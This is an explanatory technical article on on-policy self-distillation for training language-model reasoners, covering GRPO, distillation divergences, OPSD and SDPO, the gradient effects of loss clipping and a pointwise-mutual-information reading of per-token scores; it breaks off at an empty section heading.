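# Dense per-token rewards from a teacher model that sees the reference answer

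## Outcome rewards, distillation and what a better-informed teacher adds

On-policy self-distillation is a family of methods for training language models, mostly on reasoning problems. The model attempts a problem, and a second copy, whose prompt also contains the solution or some other help, scores every token of the attempt. Training then shifts the model toward the tokens to which the informed copy gives higher probability. Two research groups published versions in January 2026. By August, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review (Robert and Qader, 2026), put the number of works in the field at more than two hundred.

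The established alternative is the outcome reward. A program checks the final answer and gives the whole attempt one number, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. This measures what the developer wants, but one number is very little information about a text of several thousand tokens. Scoring every token provides much more information, though it is less obvious what those scores measure.

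### Tokens, rollouts and policy updates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Qwen3, a family of open models that appears throughout this literature, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the part before a given token is that token's prefix. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy because its probabilities determine how it acts in each situation.

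A policy update slightly changes the model's weights, making some tokens more probable after their prefixes and others less. For each token, the training program computes the weight change that would raise the token's log-probability, then multiplies that change by a number. The token becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The methods below differ mainly in where the text and the number come from.

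### Learning from written solutions

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on problems with written solutions, giving every solution token the same positive weight. The signal is dense because a 500-token solution supplies 500 targets.

During training, the model only continues correct prefixes that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own text. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. Suppose the model writes 7 × 8 = 54 in the second line of a solution. No training solution has a wrong second line, so nothing in training has raised the probability of going back to fix it, and the third line builds on 54. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes a cascade in which one early error distorts the predictions that follow. The problem gets worse as answers get longer.

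### One verdict per attempt

Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards avoids exposure bias by training on the model's own rollouts. It then has to turn a verdict on a whole rollout into a number for each token. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate at every token how much reward to expect. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek pointed out that this network is typically about as large as the model itself, and that accurate estimates for each token are hard to learn when the reward arrives only at the last one. Their replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the second network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, in a group of *G*, gets the advantage

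$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and that advantage is the number that multiplies the update.

If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives the same value, so a pointless detour in a correct attempt gets +1.73, and nine sound lines before a mistake get −0.58. These errors partly average out over many groups, since sound steps should appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, but this takes many samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other algorithms, because the advantage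 is based entirely on comparison with the other attempts. DeepSeek's team sampled 64 attempts per question.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. The same happens when all eight succeed. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), so GRPO often gets no signal from the hard problems, where there is most to learn.

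DeepSeek's team already suspected that one reward at the end might be too little for complex mathematics. They also tried a separate reward model that scores each step of the reasoning. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. This gives finer credit assignment (deciding which tokens to reinforce), but it requires training a model that can judge single steps.

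### Distillation, and distillation on the student's own text

In distillation, the training signal comes from another language model. The term goes back to 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who trained a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a large one (the teacher). With language models, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token at each position in a text, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. These probabilities contain more information than a written solution, which has only one token at each position, because they also show which other tokens would have worked almost as well and which would have been absurd.

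Closeness needs a measure. The usual one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), comes in two directions, with *p*ₜ for the teacher's probabilities and *p*ₛ for the student's:

- The forward KL, Σ *p*ₜ log(*p*ₜ/*p*ₛ), penalizes the student for missing what the teacher allows.
- The reverse KL, Σ *p*ₛ log(*p*ₛ/*p*ₜ), penalizes the student for doing what the teacher rules out.

The forward and reverse KL can rank students in opposite order. Suppose the teacher gives two ways of opening a sentence 49.9 percent each and a third way 0.2 percent. One student puts 98 percent on one of the likely openings and 1 percent on each of the others. Another spreads its probability equally over all three. The forward KL is lower for the student that spreads (0.39 against 1.61), because it covers both likely openings. The reverse KL is lower for the student that commits (0.64 against 1.44), because it almost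 never uses the unlikely one. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the task, and that moving toward the reverse KL reduces diversity.

Distillation on a fixed set of texts still suffers from exposure bias, since the student did not write the prefixes. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues proposed Generalized Knowledge Distillation, a form of on-policy distillation. The student samples an answer, the teacher computes its next-token probabilities at every position of that answer, and the update reduces the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. A setting between 0 and 1 controls what share of the training text comes from the student. Their experiments used T5 models of at most 3 billion parameters, which are now dated. Training on the student's own text improved the starting student about twice as much as older distillation methods did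 (2.1 times on summarization, 1.7 on translation, 1.9 on arithmetic reasoning). The method assumes the student can already write text good enough to be worth scoring.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by Thinking Machines, a company that offers a model-training service, described the method as a form of reinforcement learning. The student samples rollouts as it would under GRPO, but each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability of that token minus the student's. If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is ln 0.1, about −2.3. If both give it the same probability, the advantage is zero. Averaged over the student's samples, the advantage is the negative reverse KL. Switching an existing reinforcement learning program to this method can require changing only one line of code.

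In one of the company's examples, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The larger teacher, which solves the problem, heavily penalized the tokens that began the phrases leading the student astray. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it. Scores of this kind therefore don't show whether a token is correct, since they depend on the text that precedes it.

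Starting from a student that scored 60 percent on AIME'24, a set of thirty competition problems in mathematics, Thinking Machines reached 70 percent with about 77,000 prompts. They extrapolated that further fine-tuning on written solutions would have needed about 2 million prompts in total, and estimated that their approach reduced computation by a factor of 9 to 30. That calculation leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. Robert and Qader also point out that, with only thirty problems, a single answer moves the score by more than three points. The company says the teacher it actually used was Qwen3-8B, which was no larger than the student but had been trained more.

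The best available model may have no better-trained teacher to learn from, and a larger teacher is not necessarily a useful one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, gives two conditions for success: the teacher and student must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must offer capabilities that are new to the student. A copy of the student meets the first condition almost by definition, but it is hard to see what new capabilities it could offer unless its prompt contains something the student lacks.

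### Teachers with something extra to read

Researchers had used the same model as both teacher and student before 2026. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) steered a model with a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt worked, but it took up room in the model's limited context and required extra computation at every use. So they trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it, and called the procedure context distillation. The loss is the KL divergence from *p*₀(*X*|*C*), the original model's predictions with the context *C* in front, to *p*_θ(*X*), the trained model's predictions without it, where *X* is text from a large general corpus.

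Fine-tuning on the prompt itself teaches the model that such text is common, whereas context distillation teaches it to act as if the text were there. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list will not predict 64 without a preceding sequence, though it will continue the count once a sequence has started. On many of their evaluations, but not all, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one.

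Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the technique to particular tasks. Their teacher received detailed instructions, wrote out its working and gave an answer. They then fine-tuned the same model to give that answer from the task alone. Teacher and student started with identical weights, so all the learning came from the difference between their prompts. On ten language tasks, the student's score, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher with its instructions. The teacher generated the training text, so the student still got no practice in continuing its own.

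The idea's other source is older work in statistical learning theory. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) observed that machine learning gave the teacher no important role, while human teachers add explanations, comments and comparisons. They proposed supplying such material only during training and called it privileged information. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on their paper, gives the example of using a patient's current symptoms to predict the outcome of a treatment a year later. The training records also include how the symptoms developed over three months. This information isn't available when the prediction is made, but it can still help train the predictor.

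Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined learning from privileged information with Hinton's distillation. In their running example, the student has to identify cancerous tissue from biopsy images, and the teacher works from an oncologist's written reports. They train the teacher on the reports, record its probabilities for each case, and train the student to reproduce those probabilities from the images. Their analysis indicates that this should help when the privileged information makes the problem simple enough for the teacher to learn well from few examples, and the student learns faster from the teacher's probabilities than from the bare labels. The analysis covers classifiers trained on a fixed set of examples, so it offers no guarantee for a language model that writes its own training text.

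### January 2026

In both On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the student writes the rollout, as in GRPO, and each token gets its own score, as in on-policy distillation. Two groups proposed these methods independently and, according to Robert and Qader, within days of each other. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced OPSD, whose teacher is the student's own model with the reference solution added to the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, whose teacher gets feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, or a successful attempt at the same problem. OPSD still gets a signal when all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, because its teacher can score an attempt without needing a successful one.

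The teacher in these methods has more information than the student but is no more capable. Zhao and colleagues justify using such a teacher by hypothesizing that explaining a given correct answer is easier than finding it, much as checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If so, a model that fails a problem might still follow the solution well enough to find where its own attempt went wrong. Hübotter and colleagues start from a similar observation, that a model with feedback in its prompt can often identify its mistake. Unlike the oncologist's report, however, the reference solution normally contains the answer itself, and the student will have to write without seeing it. Robert and Qader consider this the central difficulty, because the information gap that produces the signal also biases it.

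## How a teacher that has read the solution scores each token

OPSD needs a language model, two prompts and a set of problems with worked solutions. Zhao and colleagues took up to 30,000 mathematics problems from OpenThoughts, a collection of problems with written reasoning. The student attempts 32 problems in each update, once each. A run lasts 100 updates, so it uses at most 3,200 of the problems. The solutions enter training only through the teacher's prompt.

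### Two prompts and one rollout

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the prompts with a calculus exercise, finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student's prompt contains the exercise and the word "Answer". The teacher's prompt contains the exercise and a reference solution, which differentiates to get 6x + 2 and substitutes x = 2 to get 14. The teacher's prompt ends with the instruction "please try to solve this problem using your own approach below".

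The student writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens. The training program then places the attempt after the teacher's prompt, where the teacher's own answer would begin, so the input looks as if the teacher had read the reference solution and then written the attempt itself. At every position, the program records the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens.

Suppose the student forgets that a constant has derivative zero and writes 6x + 2 − 5. The solution in the teacher's prompt ends at 6x + 2, so the teacher should give the minus sign a much lower probability than the student did. After the minus sign, both copies can easily predict the 5, so its score will probably be close to zero.

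The teacher only assigns probabilities to the tokens in the attempt. Its prompt asks for a solution, but the program never samples one, and the teacher writes no critique or verdict. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the method works through implicit rationalization, meaning that the model figures out how the solution bears on the attempt while processing the text. The procedure requires only that the probabilities change when the solution is in the prompt.

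Zhao and colleagues contrast this with the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), an earlier method in which the model writes out its reasoning and trains on the attempts that reach the right answer. Like GRPO, STaR gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. Their code has an option, off by default, that puts a written explanation into the teacher's context before scoring.

### One pass over the finished text

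Scoring a finished text is faster than writing one because all the tokens are already known. A single run of the network, called a forward pass, gives the next-token probabilities at every position. The program runs one pass with the teacher's prompt and one with the student's. Robert and Qader note that for a rollout of 1,024 tokens, this produces two tables of about 1,024 by 150,000 probabilities.

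Tables of that size take a lot of memory. In *When Clipping Reverses Correction*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the teacher as a separate service and found it impractical to send the full tables, so they sent only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position. The additional pass also takes time. Robert and Qader cite a measurement on Qwen3-8B in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step with an equal budget took 11.2 seconds.

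This procedure doesn't check the final answer, and many rollouts don't have one. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, followed the same protocol and found that 62 percent of the training rollouts from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 64 percent from a 4-billion-parameter model, reached the length limit without giving an answer. The teacher can score every token in these unfinished attempts, whereas an outcome reward would provide no useful signal about them.

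### From probabilities to an update

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to train on the probabilities. Their main experiments compare the whole vocabulary at each position. With the forward KL, the loss for a rollout of *N* tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_t(v \mid n)\,\log\frac{p_t(v \mid n)}{p_s(v \mid n)}$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary and *n* over the positions. The program averages this loss over the batch and changes the weights to reduce it. It treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, so the gradient passes through the student only. Otherwise training could shrink the gap by making the informed copy ignore the solution.

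The alternative is the Thinking Machines method with a teacher that has read the solution instead of one that is better trained. It scores only the token that the student wrote, and this score (the teacher's log-probability minus the student's) replaces GRPO's advantage. Each score affects only its own token, so a token that leads the student into bad reasoning isn't penalized for the low scores that follow. It would be in the step-by-step reward scheme that DeepSeek's team tried, which adds up the later scores.

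### One position with three tokens

Consider a vocabulary of three tokens, with the following probabilities at some position.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Score if the student wrote this token | −1.10 | +0.85 | 0 | |
| Entry in the forward KL | −0.220 | +0.593 | 0 | 0.373 |
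| Entry in the reverse KL | +0.659 | −0.254 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Logit gradient of the forward KL | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The score for A is ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. Multiplying each token's score by the teacher's probability for that token gives the terms of the forward KL. Multiplying by the student's probability instead, and changing the sign, gives the terms of the reverse KL.

The last row concerns logits, the raw numbers the network computes for each token before the softmax function converts them into probabilities. For the forward KL, the derivative with respect to a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so here it lowers A's logit, raises B's and leaves C's unchanged. This moves the student toward the teacher, and the update is the same whichever token the student wrote.

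In the sampled-token form, the update depends on which token the student draws. If the student draws A, which happens with probability 0.6, the score of −1.10 lowers A's logit by 0.44 and raises B's by 0.33 and C's by 0.11, before scaling by the learning rate. If it draws C, the score is zero and the logits don't change at this position, even though the teacher and student disagree sharply about A and B. Averaged over many draws, the changes are −0.42, +0.38 and +0.04, which exactly match a descent step on the reverse KL. The two forms therefore change the logits in nearly the same direction here, but the sampled one is noisier.

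Zhao and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-4B with rollouts of 2,048 tokens. They measured pass@8, the share of problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

| | AIME25 | HMMT25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole vocabulary | 84.1 | 60.0 |
| Sampled token only | 82.1 | 57.3 |

Both tests are sets of competition problems, and AIME25 has only thirty, so a two-point difference there is less than one problem. The comparison may also be confounded, because the sampled form follows the reverse KL while the full-vocabulary form defaults to the forward KL, and the released code has no clipping for the sampled form. The result is therefore weak evidence that the additional probabilities cause the improvement. The sampled form does save memory.

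### Clipping, and a reversed update

In March 2026, Zhao and colleagues released updated code that fixed errors in the prompt template and limited how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute to the loss. They explain that a few stylistic words, such as "wait", "think" and "therefore", had much higher divergence than the mathematical ones and dominated the training signal.

To measure this, they used keyword lists to sort tokens into style words and mathematical words, and averaged the divergence over ten problems. In the setting they chose for training, the average was 0.85 for style words and 0.14 for mathematical words on the 1.7B model, and 0.79 and 0.06 on the 8B model. Part of the gap arises because they run the student with thinking mode off and the teacher with it on. The style list is also broad enough to include "because", "check" and "alternatively", which can mark real steps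 in an argument.

The clipped loss at one position is

$$D^{\text{clip}} = \sum_v \min\!\left(p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{p_s(v)},\ \tau\right)$$

with the cap τ set to 0.05 by default. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, clipping prevented a collapse in accuracy on AIME24. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the cap.

The cap can change the direction of the update, not just its size. In the three-token example, B's entry of 0.593 is above the cap, so the formula replaces it with 0.05, a constant with no gradient. The loss then no longer rewards the student for raising B's probability. The remaining terms reward it for raising A's and C's, and since the probabilities must add up to one, B's falls.

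Let *P* be the teacher's total probability on the entries below the cap, here 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The exact gradient for an uncapped token is *P* times the student's probability, minus the teacher's probability. For a capped token, it is only *P* times the student's probability.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit gradient without the cap | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Logit gradient with a cap of 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.02 | 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.09 | 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.07 |

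The update now lowers the probability of B, to which the teacher gives 70 percent, and raises that of A, which the student already uses three times as often as the teacher would. If training continued at this position alone, the student would approach probabilities of 0.67, 0 and 0.33. Those probabilities give a clipped loss of −0.31, which is lower than the zero loss of a student that matches the teacher. The cap stops affecting B only once the student gives it a probability above about 0.65. So the correction works when the student is already close to the teacher, but pushes it in the wrong direction when it is far away.

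This calculation uses the published formula and is consistent with the notes Zhao and colleagues published with their code, where they warn that the loss can become negative when clipping is on. In the example, the loss is −0.17. A KL divergence is never negative, so capping the total divergence at a position could not produce a negative loss. The cap must therefore apply to the separate entries.

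Huang and colleagues proved that clipping reverses the logit gradient of every capped token, so the reversal does not depend on the numbers chosen here. Hossain and colleagues published their own proof in the same month. *OPSRD* (2026), which trains a variant of OPSD on selected positions, derives the same gradient formula.

How often this matters depends on how many entries exceed the cap. The positive part of the divergence trains the student to use certain tokens more. Hossain and colleagues found that a cap of 0.05 removes 97 percent of this part on rollouts with a correct answer and 94 percent on the others. *DualOPSD* (2026) reports about 56 percent for Qwen3-4B.

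Huang and colleagues also tested the effect in training, using four pairs of runs on Qwen3-4B. The runs in each pair differed only in whether the loss was clipped. The clipped runs increasingly produced rollouts that repeated the same text until they hit the length limit. In the unclipped runs, no update had more than 2 such rollouts out of 30. Over a full run, the clipped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many of these rollouts as their unclipped counterparts. In the pair that used OPSD's combination of thinking modes, the repetition set in between updates 51 and 75.

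The gradient suggests why. When the student has started to repeat itself, the teacher may give a fairly high probability to a token that would break the repetition. If that token's entry exceeds the cap, the update makes the token less likely. The update can also make the repeating token more likely, even when the student already overuses it. Huang and colleagues found that, inside the loops, the clipped students gave less probability than their teachers to leaving the repetition. They say this supports the explanation but does not establish it.

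These results seem to conflict with the claim that clipping stabilizes training, though the experiments differ considerably. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller model for 100 updates on short rollouts and changed only a small set of added weights. Huang and colleagues changed all the weights, trained for 200 updates and allowed up to 18,432 tokens in most runs, with one run per configuration. Short rollouts may leave less room for loops to develop. The matched pairs are good evidence that clipping can cause this failure, but they don't show that it did so in the original experiments.

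In the notes to the code, Zhao and colleagues also report training Qwen3-8B with a cap of one ten-millionth and thinking mode off for both copies. With a cap that low, practically every token that gets more probability from the teacher than from the student is over it. Accuracy on AIME24 nevertheless rose from 26.4 to 49.7 percent after 50 updates, then fell to 38.3 percent after 100. If the code follows the formula, the gain did not come from a direct pull toward the tokens that the solution made more likely.

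### Which divergence to use

Zhao and colleagues chose the forward KL after comparing three divergences on Qwen3-1.7B. They compared them by avg@12 on AIME25, which is the mean accuracy over twelve attempts per problem. One of the other two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the teacher and the student each are from the average of the two.

| | Before training | 50 updates | 100 updates |
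| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 36.7 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| Reverse KL | 36.7 | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 36.7 | 36.9 | 39.0 |

At 50 updates, the forward KL is ahead of the reverse KL by 6.4 points, or about two of the thirty problems. One possible reason is that the forward KL covers more of the teacher's distribution.

However, all three runs used clipping, and the cap acts on different entries in each. Under the reverse KL, the large positive entry in the three-token example belongs to A, the token that the student overuses. Capping that entry removes the pressure to use A less, and the gradient update then raises A's probability. The table therefore compares three clipped losses, and the divergences could rank differently without clipping.

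*OPSRD* made a similar comparison at three model sizes for its own method, which also uses clipping. Forward KL had the higher average across three benchmarks at every size, by 4.8 points at 1.7B, 0.6 at 4B and 2.0 at 8B, though the 4B difference is small enough to be noise.

### Whether the teacher should change during training

The teacher and student start as the same model, so the training method must specify whether and how the teacher's weights change as the student trains. The simplest option is to use the student's current weights for both. The student's target then changes with every update, and any bias the student picks up also enters the teacher that scores its next attempt.

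Zhao and colleagues instead keep the teacher at the initial weights. They found that this made training more stable, and it also discourages the student from moving too far from the original model. The fixed teacher needs little extra memory because they train with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones. Switching off the additional weights recovers the initial model. Without LoRA, the teacher in their code changes at every step, which they warn may make training unstable.

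SDPO's teacher can be a moving average of the student's weights, which follows the student slowly and smooths out sudden changes. Another version mixes the current teacher with the initial one. Both let the teacher benefit from what the student has learned, but the teacher may also drift with the student.

A frozen teacher will never understand a solution better than the initial model did, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't give useful guidance on problems whose solutions it can't understand. *DualOPSD* objects that the cap keeps suppressing the same parts of the teacher's signal and that a frozen teacher can't adjust in response. Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy can collapse after more than 100 updates, even when the teacher is frozen.

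### Why 1,024 tokens

Zhao and colleagues also tried rollouts of 4,096 tokens on Qwen3-1.7B, which gave the teacher up to four times as many tokens to score, but accuracy on AIME24 and AIME25 did not consistently improve. They suggest that early tokens matter more because they determine the student's approach. With a long prefix, the teacher can easily predict the student's later tokens and penalizes them less, as in the ice-cube example from Thinking Machines.

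The short limit accounts for a large part of OPSD's compute savings over the GRPO runs it is compared with, which sample eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem. It also means that training covers only the beginning of what the model will later write, since answers in the main evaluations could run to 38,912 tokens. The teacher therefore doesn't score the part of an answer where some mistakes typically appear, after the first thousand tokens.

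## What the per-token score measures

The per-token score compares a token's probability with the solution in the prompt to its probability without the solution. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to comparing the solution's probability before and after the model adds that token. This second form makes it easier to see what the training rewards and how that can differ from solving the problem.

### The score as evidence for the solution

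Let *h* be the problem together with the prefix, *v* the next token and *z* the privileged context, meaning whatever the teacher's prompt contains and the student's does not. Suppose for now that the model's predictions with and without *z* are consistent, so that both follow from one joint distribution. The probability of *v* and *z* together then factors in two ways:

$$P(v \mid h, z)\,P(z \mid h) = P(z \mid h, v)\,P(v \mid h)$$

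Dividing both sides by *P*(*v*|*h*) *P*(*z*|*h*) and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{P(v \mid h, z)}{P(v \mid h)} = \log\frac{P(z \mid h, v)}{P(z \mid h)}$$

The left side is the score, and the right side is the log of the factor by which the token multiplies the probability of the privileged context (here, the solution). In the three-token example, the student gave token B a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.7, so writing B makes the solution 2.33 times as probable. Writing A (0.6 from the student, 0.2 from the teacher) makes it a third as probable, and writing C (0.1 from both) leaves its probability unchanged.

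Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*. The quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two particular events occur together than they would if they were independent. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls the ratio inside the logarithm an evidence ratio, with the student's probability as the prior and the teacher's as the posterior.

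The probability of the solution in these formulas is the model's implicit estimate. A token can change that estimate only by making the text look more or less like an attempt that goes with the reference solution. It can't change the solution itself, which existed before the student wrote anything.

A token can score high for reasons unrelated to the problem. On one programming task, Shen and colleagues found that the word "import" and a stock opening phrase scored about as high as the choice of algorithm. Their correction subtracts a tenth of the log-probability the teacher gives the same token when its prompt contains a different problem. This raised SDPO's average accuracy on five science and tool-use tasks from 66.0 to 67.0 percent with Qwen3-8B and from 63.8 to 68.2 percent with OLMo-3-7B.

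### Totals and averages

Each token's score starts from the probability that the previous token left behind. If three tokens move the probability of the solution from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 0.05 and then to 0.3, their scores are +0.69, −1.39 and +1.79. The sum is 1.10, which is ln(0.3/0.1). For a whole rollout *y* on a problem *x*, the intermediate probabilities cancel in the same way, and the scores add up to

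$$\log\frac{P(z \mid x, y)}{P(z \mid x)}$$

This is the pointwise mutual information between the whole rollout and the context.

As in the ice-cube example, tokens that follow from an earlier mistake may score close to zero or even above it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* that without a check on the final answer, self-distillation can reinforce plausible tokens in attempts that are wrong overall.

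The average score under the student is never positive. Each score is the log of a factor, the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Averaging the factors with the student's probabilities as weights cancels the denominators and leaves the sum of the teacher's probabilities, which is 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average score is at most ln 1, or zero. The average score equals the reverse KL with its sign changed, and in the three-token example it is −0.405.

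A negative score therefore doesn't by itself indicate a mistake. Liu and colleagues prove that the reverse-KL update at a given prefix depends on how far each token's score is above or below the average for that prefix. Token C scores zero, which is 0.405 above the average, so the update raises its probability slightly.

All this assumes that the teacher and student have the same weights. With a frozen teacher, Shen and colleagues show that the score has two parts:

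$$\log\frac{P_0(v \mid h, z)}{P_0(v \mid h)} + \log\frac{P_0(v \mid h)}{P_\theta(v \mid h)}$$

where *P*₀ is the initial model and *P*_θ the current student. The first part is the evidence for the solution. The second doesn't involve the solution at all and pulls the student back toward the initial model. Suppose a token started at 0.3, the teacher gives it 0.6 and the student has learned to give it 0.6 as well. The parts are then +0.69 and −0.69, and the score is zero.

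### A context that says only "this attempt succeeds"

The derivation works for any context. Suppose the teacher's prompt contained no solution, only the information that the attempt will end in a correct answer, and suppose the teacher could use this information perfectly. Let *V*(*h*) be the student's chance of success from *h* onward. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, show that this teacher would multiply the student's probability for each token by *V*(*h*, *v*)/*V*(*h*), so the score would be

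$$\log\frac{V(h, v)}{V(h)}$$

A token that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 would score +0.69, and one that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1 would score −1.39. On a problem that the student solves one time in twenty, the token scores in each correct attempt would add up to ln 20, or about 3.0. In a failed attempt, the chance of success falls to zero, so the total would be minus infinity.

This would be very good credit assignment, though it doesn't measure exactly how much reward a token adds. The score depends on the proportional change in the student's chance of reaching the correct answer, so a token that raises it from 1 to 2 percent scores the same as one that raises it from 40 to 80. The score also depends on the student's ability, so a valid step into algebra that the student usually gets wrong would score below zero.

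In reinforcement learning, this idea is called hindsight credit assignment (Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2019). The method estimates how probable each action was, given the outcome that followed. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that divides a token's probability given success by its probability given failure. The log of that ratio is the change in the log-odds of success. For the token that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, the odds go from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of 6, so the score is +1.79 instead of +0.69. Both versions rank the possible tokens by the chance of success after each one.

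Replacing "this attempt succeeds" with a real reference solution requires three premises:

- The solution stands for success in general. Among successful attempts, it must not favor those that took a particular route.
- The model's probabilities with and without the solution are consistent.
- Each token's own score is enough, without the scores of the tokens after it.

### Whether the model's probabilities are consistent

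A language model computes the two predictions in separate passes, and nothing in its training guarantees that they fit one joint distribution. Shen and colleagues call this consistency a modeling interpretation and tested one consequence of it on the answer letters of 100 four-option questions in materials science. They ran the student on the bare question and the teacher four times, with a different letter declared correct in each prompt. If the model is consistent, the student's probabilities for the letters must be a weighted average of the four sets of teacher probabilities. Some weighted average came within 0.001 of the student's probabilities on every question for Qwen3-8B and on 80 percent of questions for OLMo-3-7B.

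However, the test is easy to pass, because the Qwen teacher typically put about 99 percent of its probability on whichever letter was labeled correct in the prompt, and weighted averages of four such distributions can reproduce almost any distribution over four letters. Shen and colleagues also point out that the result doesn't extend to the middle of a solution, where OPSD applies most of its scores.

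In OPSD's usual setup, the difference in thinking modes also enters the score, and that part is not evidence about the solution.

### Immediate scores and later ones

In the ideal case, a token's own score already accounts for what follows, because the chance of success after the token is an average over everything the student might write next. In *β-OPSD*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call updates based on immediate scores myopic, because an early token determines which prefixes the student reaches and therefore how much its later predictions differ from the teacher's. They prove that reducing the reverse KL between whole rollouts requires weighting each token by the undiscounted sum of its own score and all later scores.

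The choice matters because the student can't see the solution, so it can't match the teacher at every prefix. If it could match the teacher, all the scores would be zero. Hossain and colleagues show that even the best possible student has a loss equal to the mutual information between the next token and the solution.

The two versions can also prefer different tokens. Suppose that after token A, half of the continuations end with the solution at probability 0.8 and half at 0.001, while after token B they all end at 0.2. For a consistent model, the immediate score depends on the average probability, which is 0.40 after A and 0.20 after B, so it favors A. Adding the later scores makes the update depend on the average log-probability, which is −3.57 after A and −1.61 after B, so it favors B. If the probability of the solution tracked the chance of success, A would be the better choice, so the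 exact gradient for matching the teacher over whole rollouts is not always the better guide to success.

β-OPSD adds the later scores with a discount of 0.99 per token, so a score a hundred tokens later counts for about 37 percent. It also replaces the teacher's probabilities with a blend of the teacher's and the student's. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the later scores on Qwen3-1.7B by keeping the blend fixed at equal weights. The table gives avg@12 in percent.

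| | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50.0 | 37.2 | 14.4 |
| Immediate scores only | 49.4 | 32.8 | 13.1 |
| With later scores | 50.6 | 38.3 | 16.7 |

The later scores helped on all three tests, but much of the improvement came from undoing damage from the immediate ones. The gains over the model before training were between 0.6 and 2.3 points, or less than one problem on a thirty-problem test. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a replication in which β-OPSD did not consistently improve on the starting model. The replication isn't exact, because it blends probabilities, whereas Xu and colleagues blend logits. Adding later scores may well be worthwhile, but there is little evidence for it.

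### Two branches with the same scores

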